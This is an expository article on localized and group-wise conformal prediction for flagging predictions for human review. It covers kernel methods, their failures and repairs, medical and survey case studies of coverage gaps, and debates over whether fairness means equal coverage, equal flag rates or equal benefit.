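A kernel is a function that turns the distance between two cases into a weight. A box kernel gives a weight of 1 to every case within a distance h and 0 to all others, while the weights of a Gaussian kernel fall off along a bell curve. The number h, which sets how far the kernel reaches, is its bandwidth. The simplest local method has four steps:

1. Weight each calibration case by its distance from the new case. The new case also gets a weight, for a distance of zero.
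2. Divide all the weights by their total.
3. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and add up their weights in that order until the sum reaches 1−alpha. The score at that point is the threshold.
4. If the calibration cases run out first, the threshold is infinite.

Equal weights give ordinary split conformal prediction. With a box kernel and alpha at 0.1, the threshold is finite only if there are at least nine neighbours, the same minimum as for a group with its own threshold.

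Suppose patients are spread evenly along a scale of kidney function, and the standard deviation of a blood pressure forecast's errors rises steadily from 5 mmHg at the best end to 15 mmHg at the worst. A single threshold set for 90% coverage overall would be about 17 mmHg, which gives 75% coverage at the worst end. A box kernel that reaches a tenth of the scale in each direction raises the threshold there to about 24 mmHg and coverage to 89%. Coverage stays just below 90% because the worst-off patients' neighbours all have slightly better kidney function, and so smaller forecast errors on average.

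### How the simple version fails

This simple version no longer guarantees 90% coverage, even on average. Guan (2021) proved this in *Localized Conformal Prediction* with an example much like the following one. Half of all patients are typical, and the model predicts their outcomes exactly, so their scores are zero. The other half are split equally among ten unusual types, and the model is always at least slightly wrong about them. Each unusual type resembles the typical patients but none of the other unusual types.

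With 1,000 calibration cases, a new patient of an unusual type has 500 typical neighbours and 50 of the same type. Counting the new patient, the weights add up to 551. 90% of that is 495.9, so the threshold is the 496th smallest score, which is zero. Every patient of an unusual type therefore gets a range that consists of a single wrong value, and a flag for wide ranges would miss all of them. Overall coverage is 50%, whereas a single threshold would have reached 90%, with 100% for typical patients and 80% for the others. With enough unusual types, the local method's coverage can be arbitrarily low.

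Hore and Barber (2023) explain in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that the local threshold covers 90% of cases drawn at random from around the new patient. That rate may not hold for the new patient, who is at the centre of the neighbourhood but may be quite unlike most of its members.

### Two repairs

Guan's repair keeps the weights and changes the level. For each candidate answer, the software adds the new case to the calibration cases and gives every case a local threshold based on its own neighbours, as if it were the new one. It then finds the lowest level at which at least 90% of these cases score within their thresholds, and uses that level for the new case. In the example, the level rises from 90% to about 98%. Overall coverage returns to 90%, but each unusual type has 80% coverage, which is no better than with a single threshold.

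Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this repair is conformal prediction with a different score, namely the weighted share of a case's neighbours with lower scores. The usual argument about ranks therefore applies, and marginal coverage is at least 1−alpha for any distribution. Guan shows that local coverage approaches the target at every point if the distribution of scores changes gradually with distance and the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough as the calibration set grows.

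Hore and Barber keep the level and move the centre of the kernel:

1. Draw a random point near the new case. With a box kernel, every point within a distance h is equally likely.
2. Weight the calibration cases and the new case by their distance from that point.
3. Find the threshold from these weights as before.

Given only the random point, the new case could be any case nearby, and the kernel weights describe exactly how likely each one is. The new case is therefore a random member of the neighbourhood that the threshold was made for. So coverage is at least 1−alpha given the random point, for any distribution, and therefore also on average.

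However, the threshold depends partly on chance. In Hore and Barber's simulations, the width of the range for the same new case, computed from the same data, could vary by 20% to 25% of its average in the worst case. The software might flag a borderline case on one run and pass it on the next, and anyone who reran it until the flag disappeared would lose the guarantee. Averaging over many random points makes the result steadier, but the proven coverage drops to 1 − 2·alpha. In practice, the averaged version often covered far more than necessary, which would mean extra flags.

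### Guarantees for neighbourhoods and gradual shifts

A guarantee that depends on a random point is hard to interpret for an individual patient, as Lee and Ren object. Hore and Barber therefore derive one for ordinary neighbourhoods. Take the group of all cases within a distance r of some point. With a box kernel whose bandwidth h is at most r/2,

coverage in the group ≥ 1 − alpha − (share of the group's cases within 2h of its edge)

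The loss comes from cases near the edge, whose thresholds may depend partly on cases outside the group. If the group's cases are spread evenly over d features, the share near the edge is 1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d. A narrow kernel keeps this small, but it needs a dense supply of calibration cases. The table shows both effects for alpha at 0.1 and a bandwidth of one hundredth of r:

| Features | Guaranteed coverage in the group | Calibration cases the group needs for an average of nine neighbours |
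|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 900 |
| 2 | 86% | 90,000 |
| 5 | 80% | 90 billion |

A wider kernel needs fewer cases but weakens the guarantee. With two features and a bandwidth of a tenth of r, 900 cases in the group are enough, but the guaranteed coverage is only 54%. Actual coverage may be much higher than these guaranteed minimums, but they are consistent with Barber and colleagues' finding that protecting every neighbourhood becomes impractical when there are many features.

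The randomized method also tolerates changes in the mix of cases, provided they vary gradually across similar cases. Suppose a clinic starts to see more older patients, while patients of any given age respond to the drug as before. Each age gets a weight for how much more or less common it has become, with an average of 1. If this weight changes by at most 0.02 per year of age and the bandwidth is two years, coverage falls by at most four percentage points, to 86%. Conditional conformal prediction, the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues, avoids this loss, but only for weightings the designer listed in advance. The randomized method's bound applies to every weighting that changes this gradually with age.

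### How far the kernel should reach

Hore and Barber measure the strength of localization by an effective number of calibration cases. For a given set of weights, this number is roughly the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For example, twenty cases with a weight of 1 and eighty with a weight of 0.25 are equivalent to 40²/25, or 64, equally weighted cases.

Guan's simulations show what happens as this number falls. One used 1,000 calibration cases with a single feature, a 95% target and noise that grew with distance from the middle of the data. Overall coverage was 94% or 95% at every bandwidth, but the ranges differed greatly:

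| Bandwidth | Share of cases with an infinite range | Average width for cases with a finite range at every bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 29% | 1.88 |
| 0.12 | 9% | 1.91 |
| 0.33 | 3% | 1.99 |
| 1.27 | 0% | 2.65 |
| 26.23 | 0% | 4.19 |

At the largest bandwidth, the method is practically the same as a single threshold, and its ranges are far too wide for the easy cases in the middle. At the smallest, almost a third of cases get an infinite range and would go to a person. These cases have few calibration cases nearby, so Guan leaves open whether an infinite range is bad. It could well be useful for oversight, since it sends reviewers the cases with the least evidence about the model. Guan's automatic choice of bandwidth favours short, steady ranges and limits the share of infinite ones. A low limit would push the bandwidth up and send fewer of the cases with little evidence to review.

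*Beyond Marginal Validity* (Conrad, Isaev and colleagues, 2026) splits the randomized method's error in local coverage into two parts. One part grows with the bandwidth, because more distant neighbours differ more from the new case. The other grows as the number of nearby calibration cases shrinks. With the bandwidth that best balances the two, the error shrinks at the rate given earlier for smooth data, which is very slow when there are many features.

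A good nonconformity score makes this compromise easier. If the score's ideal threshold for 90% coverage is the same for every case, as it is for a perfect version of conformalized quantile regression, the first part of the error disappears. The bandwidth can then be large, leaving only the error in estimating the score and the threshold.

### Measuring similarity

Hore and Barber compared the two repaired methods on simulated data with up to 50 features and 2,000 calibration cases, choosing bandwidths that kept the effective number at 50. They checked coverage separately for the half of cases nearest the middle of the data and the half farthest from it. Except with very few features, the randomized method was about one percentage point off the 90% target in each half, and Guan's about three. But with 50 features, the simulated noise varies so little between cases that a single threshold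 would also have been only about one point off. The test is therefore weak evidence on whether localization helps with that many features.

Results were more encouraging in a test on real data, which involved predicting the age of abalone from their sex and four body measurements, with about 1,400 calibration cases. The randomized method had similar coverage for males, females and infants with all three prediction models, while Guan's method had very uneven coverage with some of them. At the smallest bandwidth, the randomized method's coverage also stayed close to 90% for abalone of every length.

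Comparing five measurements is a reasonable way to judge how similar two shellfish are, but comparing pixels works poorly for photographs, because moving a photograph slightly to one side can change more pixel values than replacing a mole with a melanoma. Texts and agent transcripts pose a similar problem. Two transcripts of a coding agent may match on every line except one command that deletes a database, while two harmless transcripts from different projects may have hardly a line in common.

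Distances also become less informative as features are added. With 1,000 independent, normally distributed features, the nearest of 10,000 calibration cases is typically less than 10% closer to a new case than the average one is. A kernel then includes either almost every case or almost none. *SpeedCP* (2025) describes a related problem in methods that use a kernel to fit a smooth threshold function. When features far outnumber cases, these methods have to smooth so heavily that the threshold becomes nearly constant, which can leave gaps in coverage.

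A common way round this is to learn the distance from the training data. Guan's version has three parts. The first compares a second model's estimates of how large the main model's errors are likely to be on the two cases. The second measures distance along the features, or combinations of features, that most affect this estimate, and the third measures distance in the remaining directions in case the estimate has missed something. For photographs and text, designers can use an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes as an internal summary of its input. But if the network hasn't learned to distinguish a certain kind of melanoma from moles, its embedding places those melanomas among the moles, and the model looks reliable on them because of their neighbours.

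Another option is to learn a partition. In *CD-split and HPD-split* (2022), Rafael Izbicki and others group cases for which a model predicts similar distributions of answers, then calibrate each group separately. Hore and Barber point out that this is also a form of localization, with a kernel that gives weight 1 to cases in the same group and 0 to the rest. If the partition comes from the training data alone, this is Mondrian calibration, with the same guarantee for each group. But a case near a boundary may have its closest neighbours in another group.

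### Which missed cases a local threshold catches

Local calibration can catch confident errors if they are concentrated among similar cases. In the earlier example, 1,000 photographs of skin lesions look alike to the model, which gives each a 95% probability of "mole". Suppose 150 of them show melanomas instead of 50. The shared threshold of 0.65 leaves all 150 unflagged. Among similar calibration cases, about 15% also have the high score of 0.95, so a local threshold at an alpha of 0.1 rises to 0.95. Every prediction set then contains both "mole" and "melanoma", and a dermatologist sees all 1,000 photographs.

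If local coverage were at least 90% everywhere, the error rate among unflagged cases could not exceed 10%. Once calibration is finished, the features alone determine which cases the software flags, so the unflagged cases are one more group defined by features. This is an advantage over calibrating a few broad groups, where misses can be concentrated among the unflagged cases. The 10% limit holds only approximately with randomized thresholds and imperfect neighbours.

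A local threshold still misses errors that are thinly spread among correct answers. With the original 50 melanomas, it falls to 0.05, well below the shared threshold, but all 50 go unflagged. Catching them would take an alpha below 5%, which would send all 1,000 photographs to the dermatologist.

The same happens when the cause of the errors is missing from the data. In the earlier blood pressure example, errors were much larger for the 10% of patients with kidney disease. If the clinic doesn't record kidney disease and nothing else in the data is correlated with it, about a tenth of the patients in every neighbourhood have it. Each local threshold is still about 9.7 mmHg, and coverage for the kidney patients stays at 48%, however many calibration cases there are.

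Whether an isolated case is flagged depends on the kernel's bandwidth. Suppose only three calibration cases share a new patient's rare blood disorder. A kernel narrow enough to include only those three gives an infinite range, so a doctor reviews the case. A kernel wide enough to include a hundred ordinary patients gives roughly the threshold that suits those patients. If the disorder makes the drug's effect hard to predict, the range will then probably be too narrow to raise a flag.

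## How large are the measured gaps, and how far did repairs close them?

Studies of conformal prediction on data about people have found gaps ranging from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of these gaps where the groups were large, but was less effective at reducing the errors that nobody reviews. In the largest study, about a third of the unflagged predictions for people over 60 were still wrong after this repair.

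### Heart attacks in a national survey

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used data from a large American telephone health survey from 2022. Their models predicted which of 442,067 respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack (5.7% had). The coverage target was 90%, and the results are averages over five random splits of the data, each with about 88,000 test cases.

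With one threshold for everyone, coverage was 86% for men and 82% for people over 60. The flag sent 58.6% of the older group to a clinician, far more than in any other age group. There were two possible answers and no empty sets, so the formula for the unflagged error rate applies directly:

(1 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.586) = 0.182 / 0.414 = 44%

This matches the rate that Bin Tareaf and colleagues report. They then calibrated separately for each combination of sex and age band. In the table, the other error rates come from the same formula, corrected for empty sets where there were any:

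| Group | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, separate thresholds | Flag rate, one threshold | Flag rate, separate thresholds | Unflagged error rate, one threshold | Unflagged error rate, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–39 | 99.3% | 90.1% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Aged 40–59 | 95.4% | 89.7% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 7% | 11% |
| Aged 60 and over | 81.8% | 90.1% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 44% | 34% |
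| Women | 93.9% | 90.0% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Men | 85.6% | 90.0% | 37.8% | 45.4% | 23% | 14% |

Among people over 60, separate thresholds cut missed cases from 182 to 99 per 1,000. The error rate among unflagged cases fell only from 44% to 34%, because the flag rate rose to 71.2% and left fewer cases unflagged. The total amount of review hardly changed, with about 37% of all respondents flagged before the repair and about 38% after it, because extra flags for older people replaced flags for the middle-aged.

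The model was nearly always right for the youngest group, so lowering coverage to 90% required a threshold strict enough to give 9.5% of respondents an empty set. Those people would go to a clinician for almost no gain in safety. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid that keeps the shared threshold for people under 40 and uses separate thresholds for older groups. It missed about as many cases as using a separate threshold for every age group, with slightly fewer flags.

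Calibrating by sex alone brought coverage to 90% for both men and women but left it at 82% for people over 60, a gap that an audit checking only sex would have missed.

The paper doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed heart attacks. But the reported rates imply that people over 60 made up nearly half of the respondents, so at most about 13% of people over 60 can have had a heart attack. With 182 errors per 1,000, at least a quarter of the errors must have been false alarms. Probably most were, because the training method gave extra weight to the rare "yes" cases, which inflates the predicted risk.

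Although coverage for women was high, the model detected a smaller share of past heart attacks in women than in men. In a separate test with an ordinary risk cut-off, it detected 75% of women's and 89% of men's. Most women in the survey had never had a heart attack, so correct "no" predictions account for most of their coverage. The study gives no coverage figures for people who had had one.

The groups are so large that chance can't explain the gaps, and within each group, coverage was almost identical across three quite different types of model. The study's main limits are that its data are self-reported and that the survey reached only survivors who knew about their heart attack. The models therefore had to recognise past heart attacks, which may differ from predicting future ones. Flag rates are available for only one of the three models.

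### Forecasts for Alzheimer's patients

Groups were far smaller in the Alzheimer's study by Zhong and colleagues, whose main cohort had 400 people. A model used data from one visit to forecast up to 26 biomarkers one, two and four years ahead. A later visit counted as covered only if every measured value was within its predicted range. A second cohort had 658 people and seven biomarkers. Before looking at coverage, the researchers picked the group they expected to be at highest risk on each of eight attributes, such as age or a memory test. They had no expectation for sex, so they picked men.

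They compared three recipes: a single threshold, a separate threshold for each group, and their full repair, which adds pooled calibration data and a floor at the shared threshold. The table gives coverage in the main cohort at a 90% target, with one of the two forecasting models:

| Group | Test visits | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk variant | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
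| High score on a dementia rating scale | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Poor result on a memory and thinking test | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-white | 81 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Male | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The lowest figures come from separate thresholds. Each division of the data left only about 73 people for calibration, and splitting them by group and forecast date could leave only a handful of scores per threshold. The software then capped the threshold at the largest available score, so the 55.6% reflects that cap as much as it reflects the patients.

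In their abstract, Zhong and colleagues attribute failures in 57 of 68 combinations (84%) of cohort, attribute, model and alpha to the single threshold. That doesn't match their detailed results, in which 44% of high-risk groups fall short with a single threshold and 71% with separate ones. The abstract's figure probably counts every combination in which at least one of the two methods failed, which happened in more than four-fifths of the combinations in the main table.

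With the single threshold, coverage across both cohorts and both models averaged 6.1 points below target for groups at high clinical risk (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9 points). The average shortfall for demographic groups was 0.0 points, but coverage varied among them. It was about 5 points below target for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points below for people with little education, while other groups were above target.

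With a single threshold, the four clinical and genetic groups at the top of the table fall short by about 3 points on average, so the 6.1 must also reflect larger shortfalls in the second cohort or with the second forecasting model. That model assumes the same amount of noise for every patient, so its ranges fit hard-to-predict patients poorly.

Pooling calibration data without separating the groups lowered coverage for patients with a high dementia score from 82.5% to 75%, because the larger calibration set produced a slightly lower shared threshold. The low figures for combinations of risk factors also come from this shared threshold. Among APOE4 carriers with a high dementia score, the full repair raised coverage from 64% to 86%, probably a difference of only five visits.

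Across all attributes, the full repair raised coverage by an average of 4.3 points compared with a single threshold and 9.5 points compared with separate thresholds. The ranges widened mainly where forecasts were poor. For patients with a high dementia score, they were about twice as wide as under the pooled single threshold. The conditional method of Gibbs and colleagues reached almost the same coverage but typically needed wider ranges for the clinical groups.

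Separate thresholds had the same kind of benefit in an earlier study of brain-volume forecasts. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and group-specific ranges by sex, race, education, diagnosis and APOE4 status. The group-specific ranges reached the target by widening for the groups that had been below it.

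Repairs had greater drawbacks on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) found that a single threshold met its 90% coverage target overall but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups. Existing repairs often raised coverage in those groups by producing much longer lists of possible answers, and the results of localized calibration also varied more between runs.

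Zhong, Tai and colleagues' own method learns a few typical distributions of nonconformity scores and describes each patient as a mixture of them. It then converts each score to a percentile of that patient's mixture and applies one threshold to the percentiles. If the estimated distributions were exactly right, every group defined by the features would have the same coverage, including groups that nobody had named. Because the distributions are estimates, only the usual average guarantee is certain. The team reports smaller gaps between groups than with earlier repairs, with lists that were shorter or about as long.

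### Parkinson's patients with incomplete records

Cases with missing information can also be the ones a method covers badly. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) classified 3,434 participants in a Canadian research network: 2,853 with Parkinson's disease, 171 with atypical parkinsonian or other neurological conditions, and 410 healthy controls. The typical participant lacked about three quarters of the data the models could use. Each participant served as a test case three times, for a total of 10,302 test records.

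A model that always gave its most probable answer was right for 89% of all records but only 10% of the atypical ones. With a separate threshold for each diagnosis, the prediction sets contained the right answer for 98% of atypical records, against a target of 95%, and for 93% of records in the other two groups, against a target of 90%. The sets held an average of 1.85 of the three possible answers. Coverage was above target partly because the software filled every empty set with the most probable answer. Under the standard flag rule, these cases would pass without review.

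A rare diagnosis could have good coverage and still often be wrong when it was the only answer. In one variant, which combined 21 sets of predictions based on different models and assumptions about the missing data, coverage of atypical records was 97%. Yet of the 298 records for which "atypical" was the only answer, 60% had a different diagnosis. Parkinson's disease records alone outnumbered atypical ones by about 17 to 1, an imbalance similar to the earlier example with 980 moles and 20 melanomas.

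A more elaborate rule added answers to the sets from this variant whenever doing so lowered an estimated penalty for errors and long lists. Its coverage for healthy controls was 90.7% overall, but varied with how much information was missing. Bi and colleagues ranked records by the amount of missing information, giving more weight to the data that mattered most to one of their models. The group with the most missing information contained 94 of the 115 healthy-control records whose sets left out the right answer. Coverage was 81% for controls in that group and 97% for all other controls.

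These 115 are not all missed cases, since a set with two wrong answers still raises a flag. Under this rule, all 1,905 one-answer sets contained "Parkinson's disease". Even if these included every control and atypical case with the wrong set, the error rate among unflagged cases would be about 7%.

It's also hard to tell whether missing data caused the gap. Healthy controls typically lacked 92% of the data, compared with 72% for Parkinson's patients, and the group with the least missing data included no controls. The cost-based rule was exploratory, and the researchers developed it on the same cohort.

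A simpler method avoided the gap by listing every diagnosis that any of the 21 sets of predictions allowed. Its lists included the correct diagnosis for every healthy-control record in the group with the most missing information, but they contained all three diagnoses for 97% of the records in that group. This is reasonable for a review flag because it sends the cases with the least information to a person.

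The sets with a separate threshold for each diagnosis also kept their coverage when difficulty was measured by disagreement among the 21 sets of predictions. In the fifth of records with the most disagreement, coverage was 93% for Parkinson's patients and 94% for healthy controls, about the same as in the whole cohort. Bi and colleagues didn't test a single shared threshold, so their results don't show how much calibrating by diagnosis helped.

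### When a single threshold leaves no clear gap

Even a seemingly large difference between groups may be mostly noise. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted what 4,591 Americans thought about the future effects of AI, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. They divided the respondents into twelve groups by race and education and repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data. With a 90% coverage target and one threshold for everyone, the best-covered and worst-covered groups were 13.5 percentage points apart in an average split.

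But some of the groups had only 30 to 60 test cases per split. Even if all twelve had a true coverage of 90%, the highest and lowest measured coverage would differ by about 12 points by chance. That is close to the 11.5-point gap Rafe and Das found before applying survey weights, which count some respondents more than others to match the American population.

Averaging each group's coverage over all 100 splits removes much of this noise. The averages ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%, with seven of the twelve groups between 88% and 91.1%. The lowest was for the 151 Black college graduates. Chance could easily produce a 3.3-point shortfall in a group that small, particularly when it is the lowest of twelve. The survey therefore gives no clear evidence that a single threshold under-covered any group.

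Rafe and Das conclude that separate thresholds made matters worse, because the average gap within a split rose from 13.5 to 14.7 points. But when results are averaged over all splits, separate thresholds narrowed the range to 89.7–93.5%. These results can both be true because some thresholds came from as few as 32 calibration cases, so they varied a lot from split to split but were about right on average. That variation matters to a designer who calibrates only once.

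Moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the shared one reduced the gap to 13.3 points, about the same as with no repair. Using the survey weights in calibration increased it to 17.7 points. None of these versions would be practical as a flag, because the average prediction set contained more than three of the five answers and most respondents would presumably need review.

Skin-image studies give less precise results. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025) uses an 80% coverage target and reports that the right diagnosis was among the model's top two for 80% to 100% of patients in every age range, for both men and women. This is weak evidence of equal coverage because groups could still differ by up to 20 points, and the top two diagnoses are not the prediction set. A second image collection in the study had no data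 on age or sex, so the researchers couldn't check those groups there.

Differences between diagnoses were clearer in the skin photographs described earlier. Repairing them for each combination of diagnosis, skin colour and sex would take separate calibration images for each one, and rare conditions may not have enough, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* points out.

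### Which groups fall short, and how precisely anyone knows

Across these studies, coverage was lowest where the prediction was hardest, and demographic labels helped identify those cases only in some settings. Age and sex mattered in the heart study because heart attacks are much more common among older people and men, so a prediction of "no" is more likely to be wrong for them. In the Alzheimer's study, severe symptoms and genetic risk were more consistent signs of low coverage than demographic labels. Coverage for men was slightly above the 90% target in one cohort and about 2 points below it in the other, while coverage for non-white patients was above the target in both.

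The studies differ enormously in how precisely they can measure a gap. The table gives the standard error that each study's smallest main group would have if its coverage were exactly on target and its cases were independent:

| Study | Smallest main group | Standard error of its coverage | Unflagged error rate reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | About 20,000 people | 0.2 points | For people over 60, with one threshold |
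| Alzheimer's (Zhong and colleagues) | 40 visits | 4.7 points | No |
| Parkinson's (Bi and colleagues) | 171 people | 1.7 points | For records with "atypical" as the only answer |
| Opinions on AI (Rafe and Das) | 105 people | 2.9 points | No |

The Alzheimer's figure is optimistic because several visits can come from the same patient. A group would need about 550 independent cases to measure coverage near 90% to within 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

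Only two of the four studies report any error rate for unflagged cases, and neither reports it for all its groups. This rate is also harder to estimate than coverage because it excludes flagged cases, which leaves a smaller sample. If a flag sent 60% of the visits in the smallest Alzheimer's group to a doctor for review, 16 visits would remain, and one extra error among them would raise the estimated rate by about 6 percentage points.

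## Does equal coverage mean that people are reviewed fairly?

Calibrating each group separately brings the groups' coverage closer together, but it also changes who gets reviewed. In the heart attack survey, it raised the flag rate for people over 60 from 59% to 71%. Researchers disagree about whether a fair system should equalize coverage, flag rates or the benefit people get from the prediction sets.

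### The case for equal coverage

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proposes equalized coverage as a fairness aim. Prediction sets should contain the right answer equally often in every protected group, such as groups defined by race or sex, so that users can rely on them equally for everyone. If a model predicts one group poorly, that group's sets become visibly larger than those of other groups.

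They tested this on data from 15,656 Americans, predicting each person's use of medical services with a target of 90% coverage. A single threshold gave every predicted range a width of 2.91 on a logarithmic scale and covered 92% of non-white people but only 87% of white people. Separate thresholds for the two groups brought coverage to 90% in both, with average widths of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

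Romano and colleagues acknowledge that some would call these unequal widths unfair. They reply that the difference reveals a real gap in how well the model serves each group, which should prompt someone to collect more data or find better features. Their ideal is equal coverage with equal widths. They also want to keep the statistical assessment separate from the decision it informs. That is hard when the prediction set is used as a flag, because the set then also determines who gets a human review.

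Equal coverage is useful for flags when there are two possible answers and no prediction set is empty, because the same share of each group then gets a wrong answer that nobody reviews.

The method requires each new person's group as an input, and the law sometimes forbids decision-makers from using that information. Romano and colleagues point out that ignoring it can also be unfair. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk.

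*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) instead proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome. In the heart attack survey, this would mean comparing coverage for women and men who had had a heart attack. Correct "no" predictions for healthy women could then no longer hide poor coverage of women who had had one. This aim is generally incompatible with equal overall coverage across groups.

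### Why equal coverage leads to unequal review

For a given model and nonconformity score, a group's threshold determines both its coverage and its flag rate, so setting the threshold for 90% coverage also fixes the flag rate. A harder group usually needs a higher threshold, and therefore more review. Two groups will have equal flag rates at 90% coverage only if they happen to need the same amount of review to reach it.

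*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025) presents this as an impossibility result for groups with different base rates, meaning different shares of people with a given outcome. The proof needs further conditions, because different base rates alone don't create the conflict. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another have a disease, and the model's predictions for the second group mirror those for the first. The scores of the right answers then have the same distribution in both groups, so a single threshold gives equal coverage and equal flag rates. The conflict comes from differences in how hard the groups' cases are to predict, which often accompany differences in base rates.

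When there are two possible answers and no empty sets, equal coverage means that the group with more flags also has a higher error rate among its unflagged cases. A designer could try to equalize that error rate across groups instead. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows that a system that can hand over cases can equalize several kinds of error rate among the cases it decides itself, even when base rates differ between groups.

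Tasar measured the conflict on six public datasets, using five types of model, a 90% target and 100 random splits of the data. The table gives the gaps between two groups in percentage points. The groups are by race for repeat offending, by age for bank marketing and by sex for the rest:

| Prediction | Coverage gap, single threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Flag-rate gap, single threshold | Flag-rate gap, separate thresholds |
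|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Income (American Community Survey) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Repeat offending (COMPAS) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| Credit risk in Germany | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| Credit default in Taiwan | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |
| Response to bank marketing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

According to Tasar, separate thresholds reduced the average coverage gap by 26% and increased the average flag-rate gap by 143%. The flag-rate gap grew in all six datasets, but the coverage gap shrank in only two and grew in three. The published averages aren't the plain means of the six datasets' results, which would give a 6% reduction in the coverage gap and an increase of about 170% in the flag-rate gap. So the evidence that flagging became more unequal is much stronger than the evidence that the coverage gap fell by 26%.

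Small samples explain some of the odd results. The German data had only 200 test cases per split, so two groups with the same true coverage would differ by at least 3.4 points in a typical split. The study is a single-author preprint, and its 832,000 evaluations reuse the same six datasets.

The reviewers were simulated and gave the right answer with a fixed probability, however hard the case was. Tasar also found that standard fairness checks on the model's top answers gave identical results for every conformal method, because calibration doesn't change those answers. An audit of only those answers would not show that one group was getting far more human review.

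### Experiments with human decision-makers

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how prediction sets affect people's decisions. They recruited 600 participants online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with 20 options to choose from; identifying someone's occupation from a short biography; and recognising an emotion in a voice recording.

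Within each task, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four equal arms. Participants in the first arm had no help. Those in the second saw prediction sets from a single threshold, and those in the third saw sets with a separate threshold for each group. Both methods targeted 90% coverage. Participants in the fourth arm saw sets from a non-conformal method that fixes the average number of answers per set. After 20 practice rounds, each person answered 50 questions, for a total of 30,000 responses. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

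For each group of cases, they estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. They then divided the largest improvement by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means that every group benefited equally:

| Task | Groups compared | Benefit ratio, single threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds | Gap in average set size, single threshold | Gap in average set size, separate thresholds |
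|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 | 3.16 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Emotion from a voice | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Equalizing coverage between groups made the benefits of prediction sets less equal in all three tasks. When participants saw sets from a single threshold, their odds of answering correctly were 8% higher than without help for photographs of older people and 34% higher for photographs of younger people. With sets from separate thresholds, the odds were 9% lower for older people and 37% higher for younger people. Neither figure for older people is statistically significant on its own, so the consistent pattern across tasks is better evidence than the result of any one task.

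Cresswell and colleagues' explanation is that short lists help people more than long ones, especially lists with a single answer, and that equalizing coverage gives the harder group longer lists. They therefore recommend equalizing either the average list length or the share of lists with a single answer. In a flag scheme, equalizing that share amounts to equalizing flag rates.

However, differences in set size don't explain all of the inequality. In the biography task, the non-conformal method gave men and women nearly identical average set sizes, but its benefit ratio was 1.34, about as unequal as with separate thresholds.

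In the experiments, participants decided every case, including those with a one-answer set, whereas a flag sends people only the other cases. If a harder group gets larger sets, a flag would send more of its cases to people, although each list would help the reviewers less. The ratio measures improvement over having no help, so if people were already less accurate for older faces, equal benefits would largely preserve that gap.

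### Equalizing set size

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and four tasks, adding income prediction to the earlier three. In every task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with more equal set sizes and less equal under methods with more equal coverage. It is hard to tell whether set sizes or coverage explains this, because methods that narrowed one gap usually widened the other. Each trend also rests on only five methods.

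In this study, Liu and colleagues used language models in place of human decision-makers and compared them with the earlier human data on the three shared tasks. As with the human participants, separate thresholds led to less equal benefits between groups than a single threshold in each task, but the size of the effect was often very different. For voice recordings, separate thresholds gave one group a 28% larger benefit with human participants and a 79% larger benefit with the language model. For biographies, the figures were 33% and 8%. The method is therefore more useful for ranking designs than for predicting how unequal their results will be. Liu and colleagues see it as an advantage that language models don't get tired, but this also means that the experiment can't show how a long queue affects reviewers.

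Their preferred method, which sets thresholds for clusters of similar answers and ignores demographic groups, best balanced equal benefits with helpful lists. Another method, which limits the size of the lists and lets coverage vary, spread the benefits more equally in two tasks but helped the decision-maker less.

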